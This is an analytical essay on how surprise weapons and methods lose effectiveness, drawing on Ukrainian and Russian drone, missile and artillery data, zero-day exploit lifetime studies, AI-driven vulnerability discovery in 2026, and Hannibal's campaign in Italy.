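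Guided rockets lost effectiveness more slowly than Excalibur. Ukraine first fired them from American HIMARS launchers in the summer of 2022 and destroyed many Russian ammunition depots and command posts. RUSI's *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), which uses data from the Ukrainian armed forces, puts their hit rate at nearly 70 percent in 2022, around 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often about 8 percent in 2025.

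RUSI attributes the decline mainly to Russian air defence crews, who learned to track and shoot down the rockets. A Ukrainian official quoted by the Post blamed jamming and said the rockets had become "completely ineffective" by the second year. The Post also reported that Kyiv still considered them effective in 2024. Both jamming and interception probably contributed. Russia also learned to use fewer interceptors against each missile, which a hit rate does not measure.

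Ukraine could raise the rockets' hit rate again by combining them with other weapons, good intelligence and its own jamming. These combined attacks took longer to prepare, so Ukraine attacked less often and left many targets alone. The rockets were doing much less damage overall than in 2022, so a planner who looked only at the hit rate of the combined attacks would wrongly think the rockets had recovered.

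### Drones, jammers and fibre-optic cable

At first, most small drones at the front were radio-controlled. The pilot sends commands and the drone sends back video, both by radio, so a jammer can cut either link. By 2023 Russia had at least one major jamming system for every 10 kilometres of front, according to a RUSI report quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*. The report estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, though many of these losses had causes other than jamming.

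Drone makers changed frequencies, and jamming crews followed them. Patt told Congress that a Ukrainian radio lasted about three months before someone had to reprogram or replace it, and that a new weapon was at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appeared. A countermeasure may take much longer to spread along the front. Neither period is a measured average. Patt credits the examples to Watling, whose research relies heavily on interviews with soldiers and engineers. The two-week figure does not apply to weapons in general, since Excalibur and the guided rockets stayed accurate for months.

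Patt also said that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones achieved about 50 percent efficiency, while those that depended on companies for changes struggled to reach 20 percent. A unit with skilled programmers may also have better pilots, so software probably does not explain the whole difference. But a unit would benefit from changing a frequency the same evening instead of waiting for a factory.

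In 2024 Russia began using drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them in flight. The cable carries both the commands and the video, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. Russia used these drones heavily in its Kursk region in early 2025 against Ukrainian supply roads, and Ukraine soon built its own.

The fibre-optic cable makes a drone heavier and can snag or break. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, describes Russian developers fitting a 40-kilometre cable to a larger drone, the Molniya, which reduced its warhead size and range. Armies counter fibre-optic drones mainly by physical means, such as nets over roads, shotguns, small interceptor drones and attacks on the pilots. Every stretch of road needs its own net, whereas one jammer can protect a wide area against many radio-controlled drones at once.

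Radio-controlled drones remained in use after fibre-optic ones arrived. They are cheaper, can manoeuvre more freely, and still work where jamming is weak. As long as an enemy may use either kind, a unit has to pay for both jammers and nets.

### Shahed drones in 2025

Russia has fired the Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design, at Ukrainian cities since the autumn of 2022. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, found that the drones were getting through more often by 2025, the opposite of what would be expected if the method simply lost effectiveness with use. The figures below combine his monthly totals into quarters and include the decoys that Russia launches alongside the armed drones.

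| 2025 | Launches | Hits | Hits per 100 launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 10,731 | 569 | 5.3 |
| April–June | 11,863 | 1,853 | 15.6 |
| July–September | 16,068 | 2,140 | 13.3 |
| October–December | 15,876 | 2,701 | 17.0 |

Anokhin gives several reasons. Russia attacked more places near the front and the border, which shortened the drones' flights. It fitted antennas that resist jamming, and added cameras and modems so operators could steer some drones around the defences. He considers the number of drones the most important cause, because they use up Ukraine's ammunition.

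His monthly figures only partly support this last explanation. Russia launched fewer drones in April than in February (2,422, down from 3,904), but the hit rate rose from under 3 percent to nearly 16 percent. Attacks with hundreds of drones also tended to have the lowest hit rates, sometimes around 5 percent, while attacks with 100 to 200 drones could reach 40 or 50 percent. Large attacks often flew deep into Ukraine and included more decoys, so the comparison does not prove that numbers are unimportant, but it suggests that the choice of target and the drones' new equipment mattered a great deal. The spring jump was abrupt enough that a change in how Ukraine recorded hits may also have contributed.

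Ukraine's reported interception rate depends on what is counted as an interception. Anokhin's table counts every drone that did not hit something as intercepted, which gives a rate of about 87 percent for 2025. Black Country Radio's *Russian suicide drone launches quadruple this year* (2025) reports CSIS data in which Ukraine destroyed about 64 percent of the drones in the first ten months of 2025, down from 68 percent in 2024. The two counts evidently differ in how they treat the many drones that crash, run out of fuel or lose their way because of jamming. Atalan and Jensen's *Breaking Down Russian Missile Salvos* also counts missing drones and missiles as intercepted, and reports a rate of 84 percent for the two years to October 2024. Comparing that rate with the 64 percent would wrongly suggest that Ukraine's defences had collapsed.

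### Interceptor drones and jet-powered Shaheds in 2026

Ukraine's air defences recovered in 2026 and then weakened again. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) reports that the interception rate rose from 80.2 percent in December 2025 to 90 percent in March. Ukraine had begun to use large numbers of interceptor drones, which are much cheaper than missiles, so Russia could no longer exhaust the defences so easily by launching more Shaheds. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes a peak in the contest in mid-May, when Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week and Ukraine shot down a large share of them. Russian attacks then declined noticeably.

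Russia responded with a jet-powered Shahed, which is too fast for many of the interceptors Ukraine had built against the propeller version. Russia launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine shot down a smaller share of all drones. Anokhin had already mentioned growing reports of the new drone at the end of 2025, along with some successful interceptions. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for not expecting Russia to use it in such numbers. Israel similarly knew about Egypt's weapons in 1973 but failed to prepare for them.

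By September 30, Ukraine's air force was reporting that it had shot down or jammed 84 percent of the jet drones, a record according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). The figure for November 22 to 28 was 77 percent. Because 84 percent was a record, the drop may be ordinary variation rather than a sign that Ukraine's defences had got worse.

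The average for November also hides a difference between jet drones and the rest. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 91 percent of the other drones that week. The overall rate was only about 83 percent because 1,126 of more than 1,900 drones were jets, by the count of the Ukrainian news site h.ua (2026). Ukraine was still stopping ordinary Shaheds about as well as it had stopped drones in the spring, but Russia was sending fewer of them. Some 255 jet drones got past the defences, compared with roughly 70 of all the others, according to Vivdych.

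About five months after Russia began using jet drones on a large scale, they were still more than twice as likely as other drones to get through, so Ukraine had probably not finished adapting. It was already shooting down most of the jet drones, but it had also been able to shoot down most ordinary Shaheds.

### The Iskander missile

The Iskander-M is a Russian ballistic missile that Ukraine can shoot down reliably only with American Patriot systems, of which it had six batteries in 2025. After reports that Russia had modified the missile, RUSI's *Iskander* examined a data set compiled by the Ukrainian researcher Petro Ivaniuk. The last row of the table, from The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026), uses an outside estimate of launches and also includes hypersonic missiles.

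| Period | Missiles launched | Intercepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–May 2025 | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June–September 2025 | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| October 1–24, 2025 | 78 | 14 | 18% |
| September–November 2026 | About 331 | 26 | About 8% |

RUSI finds a downward trend in Ukraine's interception of Iskander missiles since about 2024, with a brief recovery in mid-2025. One of three explanations it considers for the decline that autumn is that Russia fired the missile on a higher path, giving up range so that it came down faster and could turn more sharply. Many of the targets that year were within 200 kilometres of Russian-held territory, close enough to allow this. But Patriot's newest interceptor can hit missiles faster than the Iskander, so a steeper dive should not defeat it easily.

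RUSI found no direct evidence of better decoys, though they would fit the reports of a software update, since a decoy has to send convincing false signals to the interceptor's radar. RUSI thinks the third explanation, larger and better coordinated attacks, is unlikely, because Ukraine seems to have done better against Iskanders when Russia fired more of them at once.

The averages are also misleading because the interceptions were concentrated in a few attacks. In the summer of 2025 Ukraine intercepted 37 percent of the missiles, but six engagements accounted for 52 of the 67 interceptions, and 36 of the 50 attacks had none. If every missile had faced the same 37 percent risk, an attack with three missiles would have had no interceptions only about a quarter of the time. Many attacks were probably aimed at places with no Patriot battery nearby, so moving one battery could change the national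 rate without any change in the missile.

By late 2026, a shortage of interceptors had made the figures still harder to interpret. The New Voice of Ukraine cites a Financial Times report that the Pentagon was holding up about 60 Patriot missiles, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Ukraine was receiving only 12 a month, about a quarter of the earlier number. A battery without interceptors cannot stop even an old or predictable missile, so the drop in the interception rate from 18 to 8 percent is weak evidence that the Iskander improved further.

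Russia had used the Iskander since the first day of the invasion, but after nearly five years Ukraine was not stopping it more often. Ukraine's only good countermeasure came from another country, and Ukraine could not make more of it.

### Changing targets and changing reports

Changes of target can distort the success rate of Ukraine's attacks on Russia, as they did Israel's loss rate in 1973. RUSI reports that Ukraine learned to look for factories and depots without air defences, where a small warhead could start a large fire. About 10 drones in a salvo of 100 to 150 reached well-defended targets.

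The mix of weapons also changes. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's missile interception rate slides lower* (2026) reports that Ukraine shot down 26 of 73 missiles in the first two weeks of January 2026, or 36 percent, compared with an average of 60 percent since October 2022. Cruise missiles are much easier to intercept than ballistic ones, so a larger share of ballistic missiles would by itself lower this rate.

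Some official figures are not enough to calculate an interception rate. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds and 11 Iskander-type missiles as intercepted, but does not include the number Russia launched. A rise in monthly interceptions may therefore only reflect more attacks.

Governments also have reasons to publish some figures and withhold others. Ukraine's commanders had reason to emphasise failures in their assessments of Western weapons, which they wrote partly to persuade the United States to improve those weapons. An air force has reason to emphasise success when it reports on the defence of its own cities. The figures are not necessarily false, and the gunners who abandoned Excalibur had nothing to gain by pretending it had stopped working.

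A better test of jamming would compare shots that differed in little besides the guidance kit. Crews could alternate old and updated kits against similar targets in the same week and record every shot, including those that nobody saw land. A few dozen such pairs would measure an update's effect better than a national average does, but an army short of ammunition is unlikely to run this test.

### Operation Spiderweb

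On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones launched from trucks inside Russia. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Russia had arranged its air defences to stop aircraft and missiles from abroad, and these defences had almost no time to react to drones that took off a few kilometres away.

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, spent about a year and a half preparing the operation. Its agents brought parts into Russia, assembled the drones there, and hid them under the roofs of wooden cabins on the trucks. The drivers apparently did not know what they were carrying. When the trucks were close to the airfields, the roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out, using Russian mobile phone networks to communicate with their operators. The bombers were parked in the open, some with full fuel tanks.

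According to The Washington Times (2025), US Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll estimated that the attack cost "a mere tens of thousands of dollars" and caused billions in damage. His estimate covers about 100 drones but leaves out 18 months of work by agents whom Ukraine could not easily replace if Russia caught them.

Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the attack hit about 20 and destroyed about 10, and independent analysts using satellite photographs confirmed roughly a dozen destroyed or badly damaged. Russia admitted only that some aircraft had caught fire. Part of the dispute is over what to count, because a drone can hit a bomber without destroying it, and some of the aircraft may already have been unfit to fly. Satellite photographs also show burnt wreckage much more clearly than a small hole in a wing.

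The operation relied on a surprise that would be hard to repeat. As long as Russia did not suspect trucks, Ukraine could have sent one to almost any airfield, but the first attack revealed the method. Within days Russian police were searching trucks, and Russia moved bombers to more distant bases. Ukraine evidently expected to lose the surprise, since it struck several bases on the same day instead of trying the method on one first. One truck reportedly burned before it could launch its drones at a fifth base.

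These countermeasures also burden Russia. Searching trucks slows traffic across a huge country, and bombers at remote bases have to fly farther for each attack, which wears out old aircraft. Russia also has to keep guarding against a repeat that may never come. Ukraine could reuse its knowledge of Russian roads and airfields with a different disguise, but any new plan would have to get past guards who now expect something similar.

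The destroyed bombers are a lasting gain because Russia no longer builds the two main types that Ukraine hit, the Tu-95 and Tu-22M3. The effect on Russian attacks is harder to see. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* shows that in October 2025, four months after the operation, Russia launched nearly three times as many missiles and drones as a year earlier. Most of the drones and ballistic missiles did not need bombers, and Russia had enough aircraft left to keep firing cruise missiles.

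## What data on software exploits show

Russian police could start searching trucks within days of Operation Spiderweb because everyone had seen how the attack worked, but an attack through a software flaw may leave nothing to see. Still, people often describe zero-day exploits as single-use weapons, and Axelrod and Iliev note that earlier studies expected a cyber weapon to lose much of its value once it was used. How true this is depends on which of three periods one measures.

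| Period | Starts when | Ends when | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of an unused flaw | A researcher finds the flaw | Someone else discloses it | 6.9 years on average, in data from 2002 to 2016 |
| Unnoticed use | An attacker first uses the flaw | Someone discloses it | 312 days on average, in data from 2008 to 2011 |
| Exposure after a fix | The developer releases a fix | The last system installs it | Years, for some systems |

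Attackers have often kept using the same software flaw for months before anyone noticed, and for years afterward against systems that nobody had repaired. An exploit would be single-use if victims immediately noticed the first attack and repaired every system.

### How long an unused flaw stays secret

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the American research institute RAND, analysed 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. All came from one private group of exploit writers, which the study calls BUSBY. Ablon and Bogart believe the collection resembles what a sophisticated government might hold.

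By March 2016, outsiders had disclosed the flaws behind 75 of these exploits, and BUSBY had disclosed another eight. The public still did not know about 66 in current software or 13 in products whose makers had stopped issuing fixes. Developers had removed 21 while revising their code, apparently without realising they were security flaws. The status of the other 24 was uncertain.

Ablon and Bogart estimated how long exploits last from the 127 whose history was clear enough. An exploit often combines several flaws, and they counted it as dead once someone disclosed any one of them. A quarter died within 1.5 years and half within about five, but a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. The average life was 6.9 years.

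That average is partly a model estimate, because many of the exploits were still secret when the study ended. Ablon and Bogart estimated how long those would last by assuming that the risk of disclosure stays the same every year. Their 95 percent confidence interval for the average is 5.4 to 8.8 years. The study's summary wrongly presents this range as the likely life of any given exploit. By the study's own figures, about three-quarters of exploits last less than 5.4 years or more than 8.8.

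Ablon and Bogart looked for features that would predict a long life for an exploit, such as the type of flaw, the operating system, or whether the source code was public. None made a statistically significant difference, though with so few exploits they could have missed a real effect. BUSBY had bought nine of its exploits from outsiders. Outsiders later exposed seven of them, which had lasted only 1.4 years on average. The sample is small, but one team of researchers complained to Ablon and Bogart about brokers who resold exploits to several buyers, which would make the exploits harder to keep secret.

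### Why 5.7 percent a year does not mean a life of 17 years

The *collision rate* is the share of secret flaws that someone else finds and discloses within a given period. For BUSBY's stock, it was about 5.7 percent a year. If the stock lost flaws at that rate every year, the average flaw would last about 17 years. An average life of 6.9 years implies a loss of about 13.5 percent a year, more than twice the collision rate.

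The two figures differ because of how the researchers calculated them. In a talk on the study, Ablon explained that they calculated the collision rate by dividing the 14 years into one-year intervals. At the end of each interval, they calculated the share of the stock that had become public, removed those flaws, and carried the rest forward. The 5.7 percent is the median of these yearly shares, so it doesn't depend on how high the highest shares were. The shares varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points.

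The stock also included flaws that BUSBY found partway through the year, which had less time to become public. And it included many flaws that the survival estimate left out, such as those in abandoned products, where developers had no reason to look for flaws.

The rediscovery rate depends heavily on the interval. It was 0.87 percent for 90 days and 40 percent for the whole 14 years, or 36 percent without the eight flaws that BUSBY disclosed itself. Ablon and Bogart point out that people who argue about whether rediscovery is common rarely specify an interval, and that almost any answer is possible without one.

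The survival figures are the right ones for a planner who wants to know whether a particular exploit will still be secret next year. They suggest that about 13 percent of exploits stop being secret each year over the long run, and closer to 17 percent a year during the first year and a half.

### What the RAND sample leaves out

An exploit can stop working while its flaw is still secret. Exploit writers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits failed because developers changed the code, and that rediscovery by another researcher was less common. The survival estimate leaves out the 21 flaws that were removed by such changes. An exploit therefore probably works for less than 6.9 years against a target that installs every new version, though it may work for much longer against a factory that runs abandoned software.

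The study also counts a flaw as secret until it becomes public, even if a rival intelligence service has found it and kept quiet. Ablon and Bogart could not measure how much two governments' stocks overlap, although this matters most to a government deciding whether its own secrets endanger its citizens. The sample omits 20 to 30 recent exploits because of current operations. Another group might have specialised in different software.

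Rediscovery varies greatly from one product to another. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris counted the flaws that more than one party had found in four widely used products.

| Software | Period | Flaws in sample | Found more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 2009–2016 | 1,739 | 108 | 6.2% |
| Firefox browser | 2012–2016 | 473 | 81 | 17.1% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
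| OpenSSL encryption software | 2014–2016 | 85 | 2 | 2.4% |

They put the overall rate at 10 to 15 percent, compared with 1 to 6 percent in earlier estimates. This is consistent with RAND's 5.7 percent, which is a yearly rate, while theirs is a share of all flaws. Their figure also covers flaws in the products' own records. Many people look for those flaws to earn the same rewards, whereas BUSBY searched in private and may have used different methods.

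These figures cast doubt on Axelrod and Iliev's conclusion that persistence must be close to 1. They based it on research in which only 3 to 5 percent of Chrome and Firefox flaws were found again by someone else over three years. The conclusion was reasonable for Chrome but probably too optimistic for Firefox.

### How long attackers use a flaw before anyone notices

Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, used records from 11 million Windows computers running Symantec security software. They started from publicly disclosed flaws, identified malicious files that exploited them, and checked whether any had appeared before the disclosure. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used as zero-days, including 11 that nobody had previously recognised as such.

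The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, with a range of 19 days to 30 months. Fifteen of the 18 flaws each turned up in attacks on fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, which suggests that most attackers chose their targets carefully. By contrast, the Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines, and the flaw it exploited became public after little more than two months. The careful attackers protected their exploits by using them sparingly, much as Britain protected Ultra.

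The two studies allow a rough estimate of Axelrod and Iliev's two probabilities. If the risk of disclosure is constant, RAND's average of 6.9 years implies that an unused flaw has about an 87 percent chance of staying secret for another year. The average of 312 days implies that a flaw in use has only about a 31 percent chance. Using an exploit therefore puts it at much greater risk, but it still has a fair chance of surviving the first year.

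These estimates are for different flaws in different years, and the 312-day figure is probably too low. Symantec's records began in February 2008, so some attacks may have started earlier than Bilge and Dumitras could see. They also couldn't include attacks that were still secret when they did the study. But their method missed about eight known zero-days a year, including some used in narrowly targeted attacks, and those may have lasted longer or shorter than the ones they found.

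### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz used four zero-days. It went undetected for 17 months, longer than the average in Bilge and Dumitras's data, and temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges. But the lasting gain was small. Axelrod and Iliev estimate that the attack delayed the Iranian programme by about six months, and Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months of the attack.

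An attack that needs four flaws is more fragile than one that needs a single flaw. If each flaw has a 90 percent chance of remaining usable for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all four remain usable is about 66 percent. Axelrod and Iliev judge that Stuxnet had low persistence for this reason, which gave its owners a motive to use it soon.

One of the four flaws was also the longest-lasting in Bilge and Dumitras's study. Other malware had been exploiting it for more than two years before the flaw became public. Two attackers may therefore have known about the same flaw without either disclosing it, the kind of overlap that RAND could not measure.

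### What happens after disclosure

Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks on their 18 flaws increased by up to 100,000 times after the flaws became public. Some of the new malicious files were probably repackaged copies of old ones, but Bilge and Dumitras doubt that copying explains the whole increase. Of the flaws they tracked that were disclosed between 2008 and 2011, attackers began exploiting 42 percent within 30 days of disclosure.

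These attacks succeed because repairs are slow. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which about 30 percent of newly disclosed flaws still had no fix after a month. Once a fix exists, someone has to install it on every machine. According to Ablon and Bogart, nearly a million computers were still infected with Conficker six years after the fix came out. Verizon, which publishes a yearly review of data breaches, has found that attackers now get in mainly through unrepaired flaws, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Les failles non corrigées deviennent le principal vecteur d'attaque*.

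Guided artillery shells lost their accuracy in Ukraine when Russian jammers reached the places where Ukraine was firing them. A software fix similarly has to be installed on each machine separately, but no enemy is forcing the owners to hurry, and many don't know they are at risk.

How long an exploit remains useful after disclosure depends on the target. A government that needs to enter one well-guarded network may lose its chance within days, because that network's staff will install the fix. A criminal who will accept any victim can keep using the same flaw for years. Strategic surprise usually requires particular targets, so exploits are closer to single-use for military planners than for criminals, though even a planner may get many months of use before disclosure.

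### What AI changed in 2026

RAND's data end in 2016, when people did nearly all the searching for flaws, with some help from automated testing. AI models have since become very good at finding them. On CyberGym, a standard test of this skill, they found fewer than 20 percent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and more than 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

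By mid-November 2026, the organisations that catalogue security flaws had recorded more than 100,000 new ones that year, over twice the total for 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*). The count comes from the American security firm VulnCheck, which believes that researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to figures from Google's researchers (Greig, 2026, *Google*, on the news site The Record).

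Exploitation also rose, with Google counting 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Its researchers attribute the increase to attackers moving quickly on flaws that were already public, rather than to a flood of new zero-days. For example, a security company's AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the end of the week.

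In October attackers began to exploit a flaw in Node.js and .NET, two widely used software platforms, after both had released fixes. Claessens (2026) reports in *Node2Shell* that the US cybersecurity agency urged everyone to install the updates immediately. A fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Olivier (2026) observes in *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier* that AI has left companies less time to install fixes.

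It is too early to conclude that zero-days became less important in 2026. Attacks through public flaws are much easier to recognise than those through secret ones. If zero-day attacks still go unnoticed for about ten months on average, many that began in 2026 will not be discovered until 2027. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned in its review of 2025 that its numbers may change as researchers discover past incidents.

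Most flaws that AI finds have never been used in a known attack. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher who thought AI was so far helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. This is only partly reassuring, because attackers need only a few useful flaws.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

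Finding a software flaw protects no one until developers fix it. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, started Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies and open-source developers use its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Seven months later, developers had fixed only 217 of the thousands of flaws reported to them, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) adds that Anthropic had listed nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 new fixes.

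Developers were faster than the 0.6 percent rate implied by 217 fixes for Anthropic's 37,966 findings. Anthropic said in October that its staff had been able to check only about 6,000 of the 29,000 possible flaws found by then, so developers had not yet heard about most of them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also points out that the public list covers only open-source software. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and fix flaws in their own products without appearing on it.

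Large companies fixed many more flaws than before. Olivier reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 in July 2026, up from 309 a year earlier, and that Microsoft fixed 642, nearly five times as many as in July 2025. Attackers can probably rely less on a secret flaw in these companies' products than they used to. But in a program that a few volunteers maintain, a flaw may survive for months after someone reports it. More people know about it during that time, but an attacker can still use it.

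### Has AI shortened the life of a secret flaw?

A rise in discoveries does not by itself show that people are finding the flaws that attackers hold. If popular software contains a vast number of flaws, researchers could find another 100,000 without finding most of those an intelligence service holds. Axelrod and Iliev thought the number was very large because developers keep adding new code. They cite a count of more than 400 serious problems in Firefox and 800 in Chrome between 2009 and 2012.

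If AI is as likely to find a flaw that someone secretly holds as one that nobody knows about, doubling the number of discoveries would double each secret flaw's yearly risk of being found and halve its average life, from 6.9 years to about 3.5. The effect would be smaller if AI mostly finds easy flaws that an intelligence service would not bother to keep, and larger if AI is especially good at finding the deeply buried flaws that Ablon and Bogart think make up much of a government's stock.

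In May 2026 The Next Web reported that a criminal group had used AI to find a logical error that ordinary scanning tools had missed. The group was preparing to use it against many victims at once, but Google learned of the flaw and told the developer, and the group lost the exploit before using it on that scale. Google may have found the flaw by watching the criminals rather than by searching the software, so the case is weak evidence of how often two searchers find the same flaw.

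Anthropic's list of findings records duplicates, but the counts are hard to interpret. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted two duplicates among 26,153 findings in early September. Two months later there were 1,654 among 37,966, or 4.4 percent. Better record-keeping probably explains most of that jump. The share would be about 23 percent if all the duplicates were among the 7,349 findings that Anthropic had made public. A duplicate may also be only a flaw that a model found twice or that the developers already knew about.

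A direct test would use flaws that a group like BUSBY had held for several years. Researchers could run current AI models on the affected software and count how many of these flaws the models found. The flaws would have to still be secret, since a model may have learned about public ones during training. Few holders of such flaws would agree to take part, though an intelligence service could run the test on the flaws it holds.

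### What faster rediscovery does to a stockpile

Faster rediscovery lowers persistence, and Axelrod and Iliev's calculations show how much this could change an owner's decisions. As before, the stakes are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, and stealth is half of persistence. The average lifetimes in the table assume a constant risk of discovery.

| Persistence over one year | Average life of an unused exploit | Best threshold | Value of the exploit |
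|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 years | 3 | 6.52 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 years | 2 | 5.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 1 or 2 | 4.52 |
| 0.3 | 10 months | 1 | 4.05 |

The owner should save an exploit with a persistence of 0.9 for the most important two-thirds of events, but should use one with a persistence of 0.3 at the first opportunity, however minor.

In this table stealth falls along with persistence. At the rough estimates of 0.87 for persistence and 0.31 for stealth, the best threshold is 3 and the exploit is worth 5.41. If the average life of an unused flaw fell to one year, with stealth unchanged, persistence would be 0.37, the best threshold would be 1, and the exploit would be worth 4.86. It would lose only a tenth of its value, but its owner would no longer have any reason to wait. AI could therefore lead to more frequent attacks over smaller stakes.

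A stock of exploits also costs more to maintain when each exploit has a shorter life. Keeping 20 working exploits means replacing about three a year if they last 6.9 years on average, and 20 a year if they last one year. Ablon and Bogart found that BUSBY typically needed 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit, although finding a suitable flaw usually took longer. AI can speed up the owner's search as well as everyone else's, so the stock need not shrink. But the exploits in it will change more often, and a war plan that relies on one exploit will go out of date sooner. Ablon and Bogart already advised planners to rely on a specific exploit only in the short term.

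Faster rediscovery also affects the choice between keeping a flaw and reporting it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, an article on how the US government makes this choice, argues that if rediscovery is rare and flaws stay secret for a long time, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to report one. Common rediscovery strengthens the case for reporting, because a secret flaw is worth less to its owner and an enemy is more likely to know about it too. But it also gives the owner more reason to use the exploit quickly, so officials may disagree over whether to report the flaw or use it soon.

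The calculations above assume that exploits are lost independently, but the loss of one may lead to the loss of others. Several researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when someone discloses a flaw, others rush to search the same part of the code. AI could make such losses larger, because one improved model can search thousands of programs soon after its release. An owner with 20 exploits might then lose few in most months but many in a single month.

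## Campaigns that produced several surprises in a row

Someone who holds 20 secret exploits can lose one and attack with another. A few commanders have done something similar in war, surprising their enemies several times within months or even days. Their campaigns can be compared by the number of distinct surprises, the time between them, whether the method was new each time, what the victim changed in between, and what ended the run. Most of these attackers either struck again within weeks or moved on to a new victim. Hannibal was an exception, surprising Rome three times with longer gaps between attacks.

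### Hannibal in Italy

Hannibal, a general from Carthage, in North Africa, crossed the Alps into Italy in the autumn of 218 BC. That December he faced a Roman army near the river Trebia. Roman soldiers distrusted woods, where the local Gauls often laid ambushes, but not open ground. So Hannibal hid 2,000 men in an overgrown stream bed on a treeless plain. At dawn his horsemen provoked the Romans into wading through the freezing, chest-deep river before they had eaten. Once the armies were fighting, the hidden men attacked the Romans from behind. About 10,000 of some 40,000 Romans and allies broke through the Carthaginian centre and escaped. Their commander reported that a storm had prevented him from winning, and Rome at first believed him.

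Six months later Hannibal entered Etruria, north of Rome, through marshes that seemed too difficult for an army. He marched past the consul Gaius Flaminius and burned farms until Flaminius came after him. On June 21, 217, the Romans followed Hannibal along the shore of Lake Trasimene in thick mist, while his army waited in the hills above. About 15,000 Romans died, many before they could form a line, and Hannibal lost around 1,500 men.

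Rome then gave sole command to Quintus Fabius Maximus, who kept his army close to Hannibal's, attacked foraging parties and refused battle. Fabius knew that Rome could replace men and food more easily than Hannibal could. Hannibal still managed to trick him that autumn. Fabius had blocked the way out of a plain in Campania, so Hannibal's men drove 2,000 oxen up a hillside at night with burning torches tied to their horns. The Roman guards left the pass to chase the lights, and the Carthaginians marched out. The trick let Hannibal escape but did not destroy a Roman army. Under Fabius's strategy, Rome's allies had to watch Hannibal plunder their land. When Fabius's term ended, Rome went back to seeking a decisive battle.

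In *The Battle of Cannae, 216 BCE*, the Greek historian Polybius says the consul Aemilius Paullus told his troops why they would win this time. The soldiers at the Trebia had only just arrived, he said, and those at Trasimene could not see the enemy. Now the men had been skirmishing with Hannibal's army for two years and outnumbered it nearly two to one. Ancient historians often made up such speeches, but this one fits what Rome did. The Senate sent eight legions, more than it had ever put in the field. They fought at Cannae on August 2, 216, in daylight and on flat ground, where a large ambush was hardly possible.

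The Romans also arranged their infantry in an unusually deep formation, probably because Roman infantry had broken through Hannibal's centre at the Trebia. Hannibal placed Gauls and Spaniards in a thin line that bulged towards the Romans, with African infantry on either side. The Romans pushed the thin line back and crowded in after it, and the Africans turned inward to attack the Roman flanks. Then Carthaginian cavalry attacked from behind. Rome had corrected the mistakes of the first two battles, but the deeper formation made its army easier to surround.

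Polybius puts the Roman dead at Cannae at 70,000, while the later historian Livy gives about 48,000. Surprise doesn't explain the whole result, since Polybius thought the main lesson was the value of superior cavalry. According to Dickinson College Commentaries' *Nepos, Life of Hannibal*, Hannibal killed as many as 150,000 men in 20 months. This seems too high for deaths alone, since even 70,000 at Cannae, 15,000 at Trasimene and at most 30,000 at the Trebia add up to 115,000. But Rome's losses were enormous on any count, and Capua, the second-largest city in Italy, went over to Hannibal.

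After Cannae, Rome returned to Fabius's method. Its commanders mostly avoided large battles with Hannibal and attacked the cities that had joined him, retaking Capua in 211. Hannibal's cavalry still managed to ambush and kill the consul Marcellus in 208, but no Roman commander risked another army the size of the one at Cannae against him. He left Italy in 203 and lost the final battle of the war in 202, at Zama in North Africa.

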